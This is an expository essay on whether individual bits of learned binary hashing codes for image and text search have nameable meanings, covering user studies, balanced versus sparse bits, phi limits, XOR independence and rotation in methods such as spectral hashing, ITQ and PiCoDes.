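The researchers describe the score as related to the percentage of meaningful attributes in a code, but it clearly isn't the percentage itself. Four of the five original scores fell by about half or more when the researchers regrouped the human attributes, though the bits and the people's answers stayed the same. The order of the scores did not change, and a logarithmic curve through the six revised scores fits the people's answers almost perfectly on each collection. The score can therefore rank these six methods, but with only six points per curve, there is little reason to trust it on other methods.

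Liu and colleagues always put those 22 attributes in the first group because these seemed independent of the others. The 22 include "occluded", "metal" and "3D boxy", while attributes such as "leaf", "sail" and "mast" were easy to reproduce. Liu and colleagues explain the low errors on the easy ones by overlap in meaning, since a photograph with a mast usually has a sail. But differences in how common the attributes are would produce much the same list, because many more photographs show something metal or partly hidden than show a mast.

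The follow-up also tried an automatic measure based on Parikh and Grauman's model of nameable cuts. PiCoDes came first and LSH last on this measure, as they had with people. But 34% of ITQ's bits on the objects counted as meaningful and only 16% of DBC's, whereas people had preferred DBC. The researchers suggest that the model may need the repeated human feedback it was designed for. Without that feedback, the ranking of the middling methods can depend on the measure used.

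### Why PiCoDes did better than DBC

People rated PiCoDes highest, which is surprising because it learns its cuts purely to make class predictions more accurate. Parikh and Grauman had found that being nameable and being useful for telling classes apart seemed to be at odds. *Automatic Image Attribute Selection for Zero-shot Learning of Object Categories*, an earlier paper by Liu, Wiliem and colleagues, had likewise warned that attributes learned to discriminate could lose their meaning.

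The researchers' proposed explanation is that PiCoDes learns its bits individually, while DBC learns the whole code for each class at once. If training only has to make whole codes differ between classes, it can spread the difference over many bits, none of which has to make sense alone. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it, because the two methods differ in several other ways. The researchers also expanded the image features for all methods into a space three times as large and then compressed the result, and they note that PiCoDes performs much worse without this step. A fair test would take one method and change only whether it learns the bits one by one.

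Another possible explanation is the number of classes per bit. The object code had 32 bits for 20 classes, so PiCoDes could have given each class its own bit. On the scenes, it had 32 bits for 144 classes, and its share of yes answers fell from 71% to 43%. KSH, which also learns from classes through its pairs, fell from 60% to 25%. The three methods without class labels changed by 9 points or less. This pattern would be expected if many of the meaningful object bits detected classes. DBC doesn't fit it, since it uses classes and fell by only 2 points. The collections also differ in more than the number of classes, so this explanation remains a guess. Comparing each PiCoDes bit with the class labels would test it.

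### Accurate codes with unreadable bits

All the codes in these comparisons came from hand-designed features, which deep networks have since replaced. *LLC* uses a deep network and trains it in two phases. In the first, the method learns a 20-bit code for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, together with a network that turns an image into 20 numbers. It predicts the class whose code best matches those numbers. In the second phase, the class codes stay fixed, and the network learns to predict separately whether each bit of the code for an image's class is 1 or 0.

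The resulting codes classify 74.5% of test images correctly, compared with 77% for the same kind of network using its usual 2,048 numbers. On average, the network predicts 19.2 of the 20 bits correctly. Most of this accuracy does not depend on the bits having meaning, because a network trained to produce random 20-bit codes for the classes still reached 66.9%. A deep network can learn to detect whether an image belongs to any of 500 classes even if those classes have nothing in common.

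The learned codes reflect how the classes are related. The researchers built a tree from the first 50 classes by repeatedly merging those with the most similar codes. The tree isn't perfect, but it separates birds from amphibians and places lizards near crocodiles. For each class, they also ranked all classes by similarity to it, once using the 20-bit codes and once using the 2,048 numbers. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.3, compared with 0.005 for random codes.

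It is tempting to conclude from such a tree that some bit must mean "bird". A small made-up code shows that this doesn't follow:

| Class | Code | Class | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfinch | 110000 | Bullfrog | 000110 |
| Robin | 101000 | Tree frog | 000101 |
| Jay | 011000 | Tailed frog | 000011 |

Any two birds are at distance 2, as are any two frogs, and every bird is at distance 4 from every frog. A tree built from these distances separates the birds from the frogs perfectly. But the first bit is 1 only for the goldfinch and the robin, the second only for the goldfinch and the jay, and the other bits are no better. Each bit alone correctly sorts five of the six classes into birds and frogs, and only several bits together sort all six. With 1,000 classes and 20 bits, a category can be spread across several bits in far more ways.

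To check whether bits of the real code had a meaning, the LLC researchers sorted images by the network's confidence that a bit was 1 and looked at both sides. They show results for bits 0 and 16, and neither split follows an obvious attribute. They often found bits that distinguish between closely related classes, and they contrast this with DBC, which they credit with discovering attributes. They explain the difference by saying that earlier methods used simple image features, while a deep network can form very complicated boundaries. That makes sense, because a flat cut through measurements of color and texture has to follow color and texture to some extent, and people can see both. But people answered yes for only about a third of DBC's judgments, so the contrast may be smaller than the LLC researchers assume.

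Two bits are also a small sample. If 10 of the 20 bits were readable, a random choice of two would include no readable bits 24% of the time. The researchers' general remarks suggest that they looked at more than two, but they don't report how many, and nobody outside the team judged the images. The result is good evidence that a very accurate code can contain unreadable bits, but weaker evidence about what proportion are unreadable.

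In text search, too, researchers have looked for meaning in places other than the bits. Shen, Su and colleagues (2018), in *NASH*, trained a network to compress documents into short codes and to predict each document's words from its code. They judged the codes by search precision (with 32 bits, the best version reached 84% in the top 100 results on a collection of Reuters news), and they point to the vectors the network learns for words as the place where meaningful structure appears. Their design would make it easy to examine the bits as well. The predicted probability of a word *w*, given a code **z**, is proportional to

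exp(**z**·**e** + *b*),

where **e** is the vector for *w* and *b* is a number that reflects how common the word is. Switching one bit from 0 to 1 multiplies this quantity by a fixed factor for each word. Listing the words with the largest factors would give every bit a candidate description, which people could then test on new documents.

### A bit that seems to track people

The most favorable recent example is in *Self-Supervised Learning as Discrete Communication*. The method trains two copies of a network, a teacher and a student, on altered versions of the same image. The teacher turns its version into 256 bits, and the student has to predict each bit from the other version. Training also rewards variety among the codes and uses no labels.

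The first bit, number 0, is the one that seems to separate photographs with people from photographs without. The two classes shown are tench (a freshwater fish) and French horns, which have little else in common, so the bit is at least not a detector for one class. An appendix shows three more bits, each on three classes:

- Bit 17: warplanes, black storks and kites
- Bit 2: bassinets, bibs and nipples
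- Bit 121: springer spaniels, malinois dogs and churches

The paper shows 4 of the 256 bits and gives no rule for choosing the bits or the classes. It says the images on each side share coherent properties, but it describes those properties only for bit 0. The classes for bits 17 and 2 are also related. Warplanes, storks and kites all tend to appear against the sky, so a pattern that holds for all three may not hold for sofas or spaniels.

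Bit 0 may not be very stable either. In the version of the method that retrieved best, the researchers replaced the part of the network that produces the bits with a new random one every 10 passes through the training images, out of 100. They did this so that the rest of the network would not depend on any particular set of bits. Each replacement starts a new code, whose bit 0 is unrelated to the old one. If a bit for people appeared in code after code, perhaps in a different position each time, this would be much stronger evidence than one set of photographs. A single training run produces up to ten such codes, but the paper doesn't compare them.

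Search also depends little on any particular bit of this code. Mean average precision fell from 47.6% with all 256 bits to 40.4% with only 32 of them. The researchers take the gradual decline as a sign that the information is spread across the code. Bit 0 could still have a meaning, but search results would barely change if it had none.

### What one good example can prove

If bit 0 really does track the presence of people across all of ImageNet, that one example is enough to show that training without labels can produce a bit with a nameable meaning. How many of the other 255 bits are nameable is a separate question, and whether the four shown are typical depends on how the researchers chose them.

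If the researchers had drawn four bits at random and all four turned out to be readable, it would be reasonable to conclude that most bits in the code are readable, because this would happen about 6% of the time if only half of them were. If they had instead looked through all 256 bits and shown the four best, the same figures could come from a code with only four readable bits. Readers would learn more from a sentence on how the researchers chose the bits than from several more pages of examples.

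Even when a bit really does match an attribute, the training method may not be the reason. The underlying network probably already represents people, so among 256 random planes through its features, a few will happen to separate photographs with people from those without fairly well. To show that training gave bit 0 its meaning, one would have to compare that bit with the best of 256 such planes. The 2016 user study included LSH as a control of this kind, but with hand-designed features.

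It is also uncertain which concept bit 0 follows. The paper describes objects appearing alone on one side and in a scene with people present or using them on the other, so the two sides differ in both scene and people. These usually appear together in photographs of tench, which often show an angler holding up the fish. Photographs of a French horn on an empty stage and of a musician holding one in front of a plain white wall would separate them, because the first kind has a scene without people and the second has a person with hardly any scene. A few dozen of each would be enough to show whether the scene or the people fit the bit better, or whether neither does.

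## What requiring balanced bits does to meaning

A bit that is 1 only for airplanes is easy to recognize, but designers of search codes usually try to avoid such bits in favor of balanced ones, which are 1 for half of the items. Yang, Kale and colleagues (2017), in *Visual Search at eBay*, give the usual reasons: a balanced bit carries the most information, and different images are less likely to share a code. Balance also restricts what a single bit can mean, because most properties that people have words for are present in far fewer than half of the items.

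### Why designers want even splits

A yes/no answer is informative if it is hard to guess in advance. If a bit is 1 for a share *p* of the items, its average information, or entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

This equals 1 when *p* is 50%, which is the most that one position can carry. When *p* is 5%, it is 0.29, because guessing 0 is right 95% of the time. A bit that detected a 5% attribute perfectly would therefore leave about 71% of its position's capacity unused.

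The loss adds up over a whole code. With 32 independent balanced bits, two random items have the same code about once in 4.3 billion pairs. If each bit is 1 for only 5% of the items, two items have the same code about once in 24 pairs. The 32 bits then carry only 9.2 bits of information, as much as 570 equally common codes would.

However, entropy changes little near 50%. It is still 0.97 at a prevalence of 40% and 0.88 at 30%. The information argument is therefore a good reason to avoid very rare bits, but a weak reason to require exactly 50%.

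### The spectral hashing problem

Weiss and colleagues made balance part of the definition of a good code. They start with *n* items, each a point **x** in a space where nearby points are similar, and give every pair an affinity:

Wᵢⱼ = exp(−‖**x**ᵢ − **x**ⱼ‖² / ε²).

The affinity is near 1 for points much closer together than the distance ε and near 0 for points much farther apart. Each item gets a code **y** with *k* entries, written as −1 and 1. The task is to find the codes that minimize

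Σᵢⱼ Wᵢⱼ ‖**y**ᵢ − **y**ⱼ‖²

under two conditions:

Σᵢ **y**ᵢ = 0 and (1/n) Σᵢ **y**ᵢ**y**ᵢᵀ = **I**.

The squared difference between two codes is four times their Hamming distance, so the sum is large when similar items differ in many positions. Dissimilar items add almost nothing to it. Minimizing this sum alone allows a useless solution in which all items get the same code and the sum is zero.

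The first condition rules that out by requiring the −1s and 1s in every position to cancel, so exactly half of the items must be on each side. Every position could still repeat the single best split, so the second condition requires the average product of any two different positions to be zero, which makes the bits uncorrelated. (**I** is the identity matrix, which has 1s on its diagonal and 0s elsewhere.) Weiss and colleagues wanted independent bits but settled for this weaker requirement.

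With one bit, the problem is the same as cutting a graph in half. Each item is a dot, and a line connects every pair of dots, weighted by the affinity between the two items. A bit divides the dots into two groups, and the quantity to minimize is proportional to the total weight of the lines between the groups. The best bit is the division into equal halves with the least total weight between them. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

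Requiring balanced bits can exclude the natural split. Suppose a collection has two fish and four birds, with an affinity of 1 between animals of the same kind and 0.1 between a fish and a bird. Separating the fish from the birds splits eight pairs with a total affinity of 0.8, which is less than for any other division into two groups. But the groups have two and four members, so the balance condition forbids this split. The balanced bit with the lowest total puts one bird with the two fish, splitting pairs with a total affinity of 3.6.

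To get a problem they can solve, Weiss and colleagues let the entries of the codes be any real numbers. Put the codes into a matrix **Y**, one row per item, and let **D** be a diagonal matrix that holds each item's total affinity to all items. The cost is then twice the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

**Y**ᵀ(**D** − **W**)**Y**.

The best columns for **Y** are eigenvectors of **D** − **W**, which are vectors that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector is the constant solution again, with the same number for every item. The method skips it, takes the *k* eigenvectors with the next smallest eigenvalues, and thresholds each at zero to produce bits.

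Cutting at zero can undo the balance. The numbers 3, −1, −1 and −1 add up to zero, as the relaxed condition requires, but the cut puts one item on one side and three on the other.

The eigenvectors also cover only the training items, so to handle new items the researchers assume that the data fill a box evenly, with its sides along the principal components. The solutions are then waves along the sides of the box. The first wave along a side changes sign once, in the middle. The second changes sign twice, so its bit separates the middle half of the data from the two outer quarters. Both bits are perfectly balanced, but if that side of the box ran from dark photographs to bright ones, the first bit would mean "bright", while the second would group the darkest photographs with the brightest. If one side of the box is more than twice as long as another, the method uses the second wave along the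 long side before the first wave along the short one.

### How closely a balanced bit can match a rare attribute

The cost to meaning follows from the phi correlation. Suppose an attribute is present in a share *q* of the items and a bit is 1 for a larger share *p*. If *s* is the share of items with both, the formula for phi becomes

φ = (s − pq) / √[p(1 − p)q(1 − q)].

The items with both can't outnumber the items with the attribute, so *s* is at most *q*. Putting *s* = *q* into the formula gives the highest possible correlation:

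φₘₐₓ = √[q(1 − p) / (p(1 − q))].

If the attribute is more common than the bit, *p* and *q* change places.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 photographs show striped animals. A balanced bit is 1 for 500 photographs, so even if it is 1 for all 50 of these, it is also 1 for 450 others. At most 10% of the photographs it selects show striped animals, and phi is at most 0.23. The table gives the limit for other cases.

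| Share of items with the attribute | Highest phi, bit at 50% | Highest phi, bit at 37.5% | Highest phi, bit at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 5% | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.69 |
| 25% | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.23 |

Dividing phi by its highest possible value would give the balanced bit a perfect score for including every striped photograph. This would hide the fact that nine out of ten photographs the bit selects have no stripes.

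An entropy calculation leads to the same conclusion. Learning whether a photograph shows stripes gives 0.29 bits of information, and the balanced bit can supply at most 0.05 bits of that. Because a balanced bit carries one full bit of information, at least 95% of what it carries must be about something other than stripes.

A balanced bit could represent one broad distinction, such as indoor or outdoor, or a union of rare attributes, such as "striped, or winged, or made of metal". If ten attributes were each present in 5% of the photographs and never overlapped, a bit that was 1 only for photographs with one of those attributes would be balanced, and its correlation with each attribute would be 0.23. People could name the bit only by working out the list of attributes.

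A balanced bit may not be able to represent even a broad distinction. CIFAR-10 has six classes of animals and four of vehicles. If a bit keeps each class together, balance requires five classes on each side. None of the 126 such divisions separates the animals from the vehicles. The closest ones put one animal class, such as birds, with the vehicles, and have a phi of 0.82 with "animal".

Several balanced bits can together pick out a rare attribute. If four such bits are independent, their conjunction selects 6.25% of the items, and its phi with an attribute found in 5% of items can be as high as 0.89.

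### Whether search needs exact balance

Balanced bits can still be meaningful despite the limit on phi, because some attributes are common. How common an attribute is depends on the collection: stripes may be rare in holiday photographs but present in half of a shirt catalog. Spectral hashing aims for balance, and people in the 2016 user study still sometimes saw a consistent concept in its bits. Uneven bits are not necessarily more meaningful. Weiss and colleagues note that random planes can split data very unevenly, and people found no meaning in the random-plane bits.

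Training also needs some pressure against constant bits, because a constant bit can't mean anything. When Iacus and Qi removed the balance term from their training goal, every bit became constant. Their term aims for each bit to be 1 in 37.5% of texts, rather than 50%, because they wanted about 6 of 16 bits to be 1 for each text. On a collection of news stories, each bit was 1 in between 33.7% and 39.6% of the texts. So a balance term can keep bits from becoming constant even with a target below 50%.

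In *Multidimensional Spectral Hashing*, Weiss, Fergus and Torralba later dropped the balance condition. They look for codes and bit weights such that the weighted agreement between two items' codes reproduces the affinity between the items. A constant code does badly at this because it makes all pairs equally similar. They point out that the original method can get worse as bits are added, whereas the best code under the new formulation reproduces the affinities more and more closely. For data that fill a box evenly, though, the solutions are the same waves as before, so removing the condition does not by itself lead to rarer bits.

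*Deep Unsupervised Image Hashing by Maximizing Bit Entropy* (2020) presents a layer for deep networks that pushes every bit towards a half-and-half split, and reports that its 16-bit codes often did better than 64-bit codes from other methods. This suggests that balance helps, but the methods also differ in other ways that could explain the result.

Shen, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Embarrassingly Simple Binary Representation Learning*, trained a network to classify images through a layer of bits, with a penalty that pulls the probability of a 1 towards 50%. Without the penalty, mean average precision on CIFAR-10 fell by 7.6 to 11.6 percentage points, depending on code length.

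Balance probably does not explain the whole drop. The penalty applies to each image separately, so it also limits how much the bits can depend on the image, and Shen and colleagues describe it as a filter for irrelevant information. When they replaced it with a penalty unrelated to balance, on the gap between the network's raw outputs and the bits, precision was only 0.2 to 2.7 points below that of the full method. Most of the benefit may come from having some suitable constraint during training.

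### How balanced eBay's bits are

Some codes are nearly balanced without any balance term. Yang and colleagues built eBay's image search on a network trained to recognize product categories. One of its layers has 4,096 units with outputs between 0 and 1, and thresholding each output at 0.5 gives a 4,096-bit code. The researchers also trained the same kind of layer on ImageNet, a public dataset. There, 3,445 of the 4,096 bits (84.1%) were 1 for between 45% and 55% of the training images.

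Phi between any of these bits and an attribute present in 5% of the images can be at most 0.25. For a single ImageNet class, which makes up about 0.1% of the images, the limit is 0.04. Although the network learned from class labels, none of the 3,445 bits can be a detector for one class.

Meaningless bits would also split the images nearly evenly. If a coin toss set each bit's value for each of the 1,000 classes, more than 99% of bits would be 1 for between 45% and 55% of the images. The real bits vary more. Yang and colleagues attribute the departures from 50% partly to the uneven variety of the images and partly to the "capture of semantic information", but they did not examine what the uneven bits respond to. The 651 uneven bits would be a good place to look for meaning. Roughly 400 of ImageNet's classes are animals, so a bit that meant exactly "animal" would be 1 for about 40% of the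 images, which would put it in this group.

The eBay system uses separate classifiers, rather than the bits of its codes, to predict named properties such as color, brand and style, which the company calls aspects. The final ranking gives code similarity 75% of the weight and matching aspects 25%. In one example, a search for a blue denim skirt using only the codes returned skirts of other colors among the top results, and adding the aspects corrected this. The researchers suggest that features trained to recognize categories sometimes give color too little importance.

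### Codes in which few bits are on

Sparse codes are at the opposite extreme, with only a few of many bits turned on. They are modeled on the fruit fly's sense of smell. *Improving Similarity Search with High-dimensional Locality-sensitive Hashing* (Sharma and Navlakha, 2018) explains that the fly first represents an odor by the activity of 50 types of neuron. About 2,000 other neurons, called Kenyon cells, each add up the signals from roughly six of these types, chosen at random. An inhibitory neuron then silences all but the most active 5% of the Kenyon cells. According to *A neural theory for counting memories*, a Kenyon cell tends to fire either not at all or only a few times per odor, so the result is close to a binary code with about 100 ones. *A neural algorithm for a fundamental computing problem* (Dasgupta, Stevens and Navlakha, 2017) identified this process as a variant of locality-sensitive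 hashing, which lets a fly apply what it has learned about one odor to similar ones.

On average, each cell is on for 5% of odors, so it could exactly match an attribute that 5% of odors have. Some cells can still be on more often than others, because the rule fixes only the number of active cells per odor. A sparse code must also be longer to carry the same information. About 224 independent bits that are each on 5% of the time carry as much as 64 balanced ones.

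The fly's connections are largely random in this model, but Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020) learn them from data in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search*. Each unit has a reference point, and for every training item, the unit that responds most strongly moves its point towards the item. In the simplest version, this is a form of *k*-means clustering, a standard way of grouping items around centers. After training, an item's code has a 1 for the few units that respond most strongly to it, so a 1 means that the item is near a particular reference point. Items near the same point are more likely to have something obvious in common than items in the same half of the space, which is all that a 1 from a plane indicates.

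Ryali and colleagues tested these codes only for search, where they did well. A sparse code is stored as the positions of its ones, so a code with 2 of 40 units on takes 12 bits. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, these 12-bit codes reached a mean average precision of 44.4%, compared with 41.2% for ITQ and 29.0% for spectral hashing, both using 16 bits.

The best share of active units was about 5% on MNIST but 0.25% on CIFAR-10, where the researchers chose 0.5%. Units that are active so rarely can be too narrow to fit the usual names. Each CIFAR-10 class makes up 10% of the images, so a unit that is on for 0.5% of them can have a phi of at most 0.21 with any class. It might still fit a narrower name, such as "white airplanes against a pale sky".

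Dense codes sometimes work better for search than sparse ones. Sharma and Navlakha compared the fly's rule with a version that uses the same number of units but turns on every unit whose total is zero or more. The denser codes separated items better because the fly's rule gives every code the same number of ones, which allows fewer different distances between codes.

The best evidence that sparse units can be easy to name comes from *Can a Fruit Fly Learn Word Embeddings?* (Liang, Ryali and colleagues, 2021). They trained 400 competing units on short stretches of web text. In one setting, each word turned on 51 units, so each unit was on for about 13% of words on average. To interpret each unit, they listed the words with the largest weights in it. For a made-up headline about entertainment shares and a documentary on weapons of mass destruction, the top unit's words included "weapon" and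 "mass", the second unit's included "market" and "stock", and the fourth unit's were about movies.

This is suggestive, but the paper shows only three such queries, with the top four units for each. The lists come from the units' weights, and nobody tested whether they predict which new texts turn a unit on. Nobody made similar word lists for balanced bits either, so the examples can't show that sparseness made the units readable. Iacus and Qi's method would allow a direct comparison because it lets the user set the target prevalence. One could train codes at 5%, 20% and 50% on the same texts and ask people to name the bits of each. Random groups of the same sizes would serve as a control, since small groups may be easier to name whatever the method.

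Liang and colleagues write that each concept in the headline has a dedicated unit. But in their example, the third unit was also about weapons of mass destruction, so that concept was spread over at least two units.

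## Whether independent bits have separate meanings

Overlap between bits limits how many meanings a code can have, but removing it still leaves many possible meanings for each bit, especially when the bits are balanced. Two bits that nearly always have the same value can't have two different meanings. If one bit means "outdoors" and another has the same value for 95% of photographs, people will probably give both the same name. A2-Net, an image-search method that looks for attributes without attribute labels, has a training term that discourages correlated bits, and Iacus and Qi tested decorrelation on their text codes.

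### Uncorrelated bits can still depend on each other

Two bits are independent exactly when they are uncorrelated. If their correlation, phi, is zero, the frequency of each of the four combinations of values is the product of the two values' separate frequencies, so knowing one bit doesn't help predict the other.

Three or more bits can be uncorrelated in pairs without being independent. Suppose a collection has equal numbers of horses, zebras, cats and tigers. The first bit is 1 for the cat family (cats and tigers), the second is 1 for striped animals (zebras and tigers), and the third is 1 for zebras and cats. Every pair of bits is uncorrelated, but any two determine the other, because the third is the XOR of the first two.

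Spectral hashing runs into this problem. When the data fill a box evenly, the solutions to its relaxed problem include products of waves along different sides, as well as waves along a single side. Say one side of the box runs from dark photographs to bright ones and another from smooth to busy. The first wave along each side gives a bit for "bright" and a bit for "busy". The product of the two waves gives a bit whose sign follows from theirs:

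sign(Φ₁(x₁)Φ₁(x₂)) = sign(Φ₁(x₁)) · sign(Φ₁(x₂)).

This bit groups bright, busy photographs with dark, smooth ones. Weiss and colleagues describe bits like this as approximately uncorrelated with the others but certainly not independent of them. The method leaves such bits out because they add no information.

The real values of waves along the same side are uncorrelated, but the bits made from their signs can still be correlated. On evenly spread data, the bits from the first and third waves have a correlation of −1/3. Weiss and colleagues also tried using only the first, second, fourth and eighth waves and so on. This makes the bits fully independent on such data, but it did not significantly improve search.

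Even then, the bits would not each describe a different property. The first, second and fourth waves along the dark-to-bright side all give bits about brightness. These bits are independent, like the binary digits of a random number, but only the first, which separates dark from bright, has an ordinary name.

### Replacing a bit with an XOR

Suppose "animal" and "outdoors" are balanced and independent labels in a collection of photographs, and a code has one bit for each. The XOR of the two bits is 1 when exactly one bit is 1.

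| Photographs | Share | "Animal" | "Outdoors" | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals outdoors | 25% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Animals indoors | 25% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Other things outdoors | 25% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Other things indoors | 25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the code keeps "animal" but replaces "outdoors" with the XOR of the two, the new bit is 1 for half of all photographs, so it is balanced. It is also 1 for half of the animals and half of everything else, so it is independent of "animal". Tests of balance and independence therefore give the same results for both codes. The new code also loses no information, because it still separates the same four groups. But the new bit selects animals indoors together with other things outdoors, and its phi correlation with each of the two attributes is zero.

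If *k* bits are balanced and independent, all 2ᵏ codes are equally common, and a designer could reassign the codes to the groups in any way while keeping the bits balanced and independent. With two bits, there are 4! = 24 assignments. These fall into sets of 8 that differ only in the order of the bits or in swaps of 0 and 1, which leaves 3 distinct codings. If the original bits are "animal" and "outdoors", each coding uses two of "animal", "outdoors" and their XOR. With three bits, there are 8! = 40,320 assignments in sets of 48, which leaves 840 distinct codings. With four bits, there are about 54 billion.

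Only 28 of the 840 codings are accounted for by XORs, and the rest are more complicated. For example, suppose "close-up" is a third balanced and independent attribute. One coding keeps "outdoors" as its first bit. Its second bit means "animal" for outdoor photographs and "close-up" for indoor ones, and its third bit means the reverse. These three bits are also balanced and independent. Someone who inspected the second bit only on outdoor photographs would name it "animal", which would be perfectly accurate for those photographs but no better than chance for indoor ones.

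### When the original bits can be recovered

In the closely related problem of independent component analysis, statisticians try to recover independent sources from mixtures of them. Yeredor's *Independent Component Analysis Over Galois Fields* (2010) gives the key result for bits. The sources are independent bits, none of them constant, and an observer sees only XORs of them. There are as many XORs as sources, and the mixing loses no information. Even if the observer knows exactly how often every combination of XOR values occurs, the sources are identifiable if and only if none of them is balanced (equally likely to be 0 or 1).

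Suppose "striped" applies to 20% of photographs and "taken at night" to 30%, independently. Their XOR is 1 for 38% of all photographs, but for 80% of night photographs (those without stripes) and 20% of day photographs (those with stripes). The XOR therefore depends strongly on "taken at night", and a code that replaced "striped" with it would fail a test of independence. If "striped" applied to half of all photographs, the XOR would be 1 for 50% of both night and day photographs, and the code would pass.

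Yeredor's proof also describes a way to find the sources. For a bit that is 1 with probability *p*, let θ = 1 − 2*p*, which is zero for a balanced bit. The XOR of two independent bits then has

θ(XOR) = θ₁ · θ₂.

In the example this is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the XOR is closer to balanced than either source and has higher entropy. The sources' entropies add up to 1.60 bits. Replacing "taken at night" with the XOR raises the total to 1.68, and replacing "striped" raises it to 1.84. An observer who tries every way of unmixing and keeps the one with the lowest total will therefore find the sources. When a source is balanced, its θ is zero and every XOR that includes it is also balanced, so replacing the source with one of these XORs leaves the total unchanged.

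Designers of search codes want bits that are both balanced and independent, but independence can't identify the original bits when they are balanced. The usual check for independence between pairs is more useful when the bits are uneven. Yeredor proves that if no source is balanced, a set of XOR mixtures (one per source) can be pairwise independent only if the mixtures are the sources themselves, in some order. When the sources are balanced, a mixture such as the zebra-and-cat bit can also pass the pairwise check.

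Independent bits can still mix attributes when they are uneven, because the theorem covers only mixing by XOR. For example, two attributes might be independent and each apply to 10% of photographs, both among indoor photographs and among outdoor ones. One bit could follow the first attribute outdoors and the second indoors, while another bit does the reverse. Each bit would still be 1 for 10% of photographs, and the two bits would be independent of each other and of "outdoors".

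In real data, the observed bits may not come from independent sources. Painsky, Rosset and Feder (2018), in *Linear Independent Component Analysis over Finite Fields*, look for the recoding that makes the bits as independent as possible. They trace the idea to Barlow's 1989 proposal to recode data without losing information while minimizing the sum of the bits' separate entropies. Because the information in the whole code stays the same, reducing this sum reduces the overlap between bits. Their method lists every XOR of the observed bits, sorts the list by entropy and selects from the lowest upward, skipping any XOR that the bits already chosen can produce. It therefore selects the most uneven bits available, which is the opposite of what a balance term does.

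Information about how the data change can sometimes help too. In *Binary independent component analysis*, Hyttinen, Barin Pacela and Hyvärinen (2022) study sources that are mixed as real numbers and then turned into bits by a threshold. Ordinary methods for real numbers rely on the shapes of the sources' distributions, which thresholding essentially destroys, so the researchers assume instead that the sources' statistics vary across the data. They prove that the sources are still not identifiable with few observed bits, but their experiments suggest that the sources become identifiable with more bits.

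### What Hamming distances add

A good reply to the XOR argument is that a search code must give similar items nearby codes as well as split the items evenly and independently. Replacing a bit with an XOR changes the distances between codes.

| Pair of photographs | Distance with "animal" and "outdoors" | Distance with "animal" and the XOR |
|---|---|---|
| Dog in a park, dog in a kitchen | 1 | 1 |
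| Dog in a park, bench in a park | 1 | 2 |
| Dog in a park, lamp in a kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Dog in a kitchen, bench in a park | 2 | 1 |
| Dog in a kitchen, lamp in a kitchen | 1 | 2 |
| Bench in a park, lamp in a kitchen | 1 | 1 |

With the XOR, a photograph of a dog in a park gets a code closer to that of a lamp in a kitchen than to that of a bench in the same park. If photographs that share a subject or a setting count as similar in the training data, this code fits the data worse than one without the XOR, so training would tend to avoid it.

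The point holds for codes of any length if every possible code is in use. Error Correction Zoo's *Binary code*, an entry in an online catalog of codes, gives the standard result that the only rearrangements that preserve all Hamming distances are reordering the bits and swapping 0 with 1. Each of the 840 codings of three bits therefore produces a different set of distances. *Weak isometries of the Boolean cube* (De Winter and Korb, 2014) cites a proof by Krasin that, in most cases, a rearrangement that preserves a single Hamming distance must preserve all of them.

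So similarity can single out one coding where independence can't, but that coding is the one that best fits the similarities in the training data, whether or not its bits are readable. Suppose a collection consists of equal numbers of brown bears outdoors, white cats indoors, white cars outdoors and brown tables indoors. Each of the attributes "brown", "animal" and "outdoors" is then the negated XOR of the other two, and any two of them make a balanced, independent code with two readable bits.

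The training similarities determine which pair of bits fits best. If they depend on subject and setting, a bear is least like a table, and the best code uses "animal" and "outdoors". If they depend on subject and color, a bear is least like a white car, and the best code uses "animal" and "brown". All three bits have names only because of what this example collection contains. In most collections, the bits that best fit the similarities could just as easily have no names.

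In long codes, the distances also constrain any single bit only weakly. Replacing bit *a* of a 64-bit code with the XOR of *a* and *b* changes the distance between two items only if they differ in *b*, and then only by 1. If the differences are spread evenly over the positions, about 94% of pairs at distance 4 stay at distance 4. Training would have to be very precise to rule out the replacement, particularly when the only labels are rough ones such as "similar" and "dissimilar".

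Long codes don't meet the condition that every possible code is in use, either. Twenty balanced and fully independent bits require 1,048,576 equally common codes, more than a million items can supply. A 64-bit code leaves almost all possible codes unused, so very different codings can give identical distances between items, as in the earlier example of two 4-bit codings for a horse, a zebra, a cat and a tiger.

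### What rotation does to a bit

ITQ rotates the embeddings before taking signs. Every rotation preserves the angles and distances between embeddings, so these similarities provide no basis for choosing one rotation over another. ITQ chooses its rotation only to reduce the error from rounding the rotated values to their signs.

Suppose brightness and busyness are two principal directions of a collection, and both follow a bell curve with the same spread. Without rotation, the bits mean "bright" and "busy". After a rotation by 45 degrees, one bit is 1 if brightness plus busyness is above average, and the other is 1 if brightness minus busyness is above average. Both new bits have a phi of 0.5 with "bright", while their phi with "busy" is 0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second. The new bits are still balanced and independent, so they meet those two requirements as well as the original bits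 did. With 32 directions of equal spread, the typical phi between any bit and any one direction after a random rotation is only about 0.11.

In real data, the spreads usually differ. If brightness varies twice as much as busyness, the same rotation gives two bits that each correlate at about 0.70 with "bright" and 0.30 in absolute value with "busy". The two bits correlate with each other at 0.41, although the unrotated bits were independent. ITQ requires only that the planes stay at right angles, which Gong and colleagues describe as a relaxed version of the requirement that bits be uncorrelated.

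A rotation that reduces rounding error can also make bits easier to name. It tends to keep clusters whole, and people can probably describe a group of whole clusters more easily than one that includes only part of a cluster. The principal directions may not have had clear meanings before the rotation. But in the 2016 user study, people saw a consistent concept less often in ITQ's bits than in those of spectral hashing, which doesn't rotate the principal directions. The methods also differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the rotation.

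There is little reason to expect the same bits from a second run, because ITQ starts from a random rotation and improves it only to a local optimum. Search doesn't require a particular rotation. When Gong and colleagues searched for nearest neighbours among small photographs, a random rotation of the principal directions did better at most code lengths than every other method tested except full ITQ.

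### The impossibility result for unlabeled data

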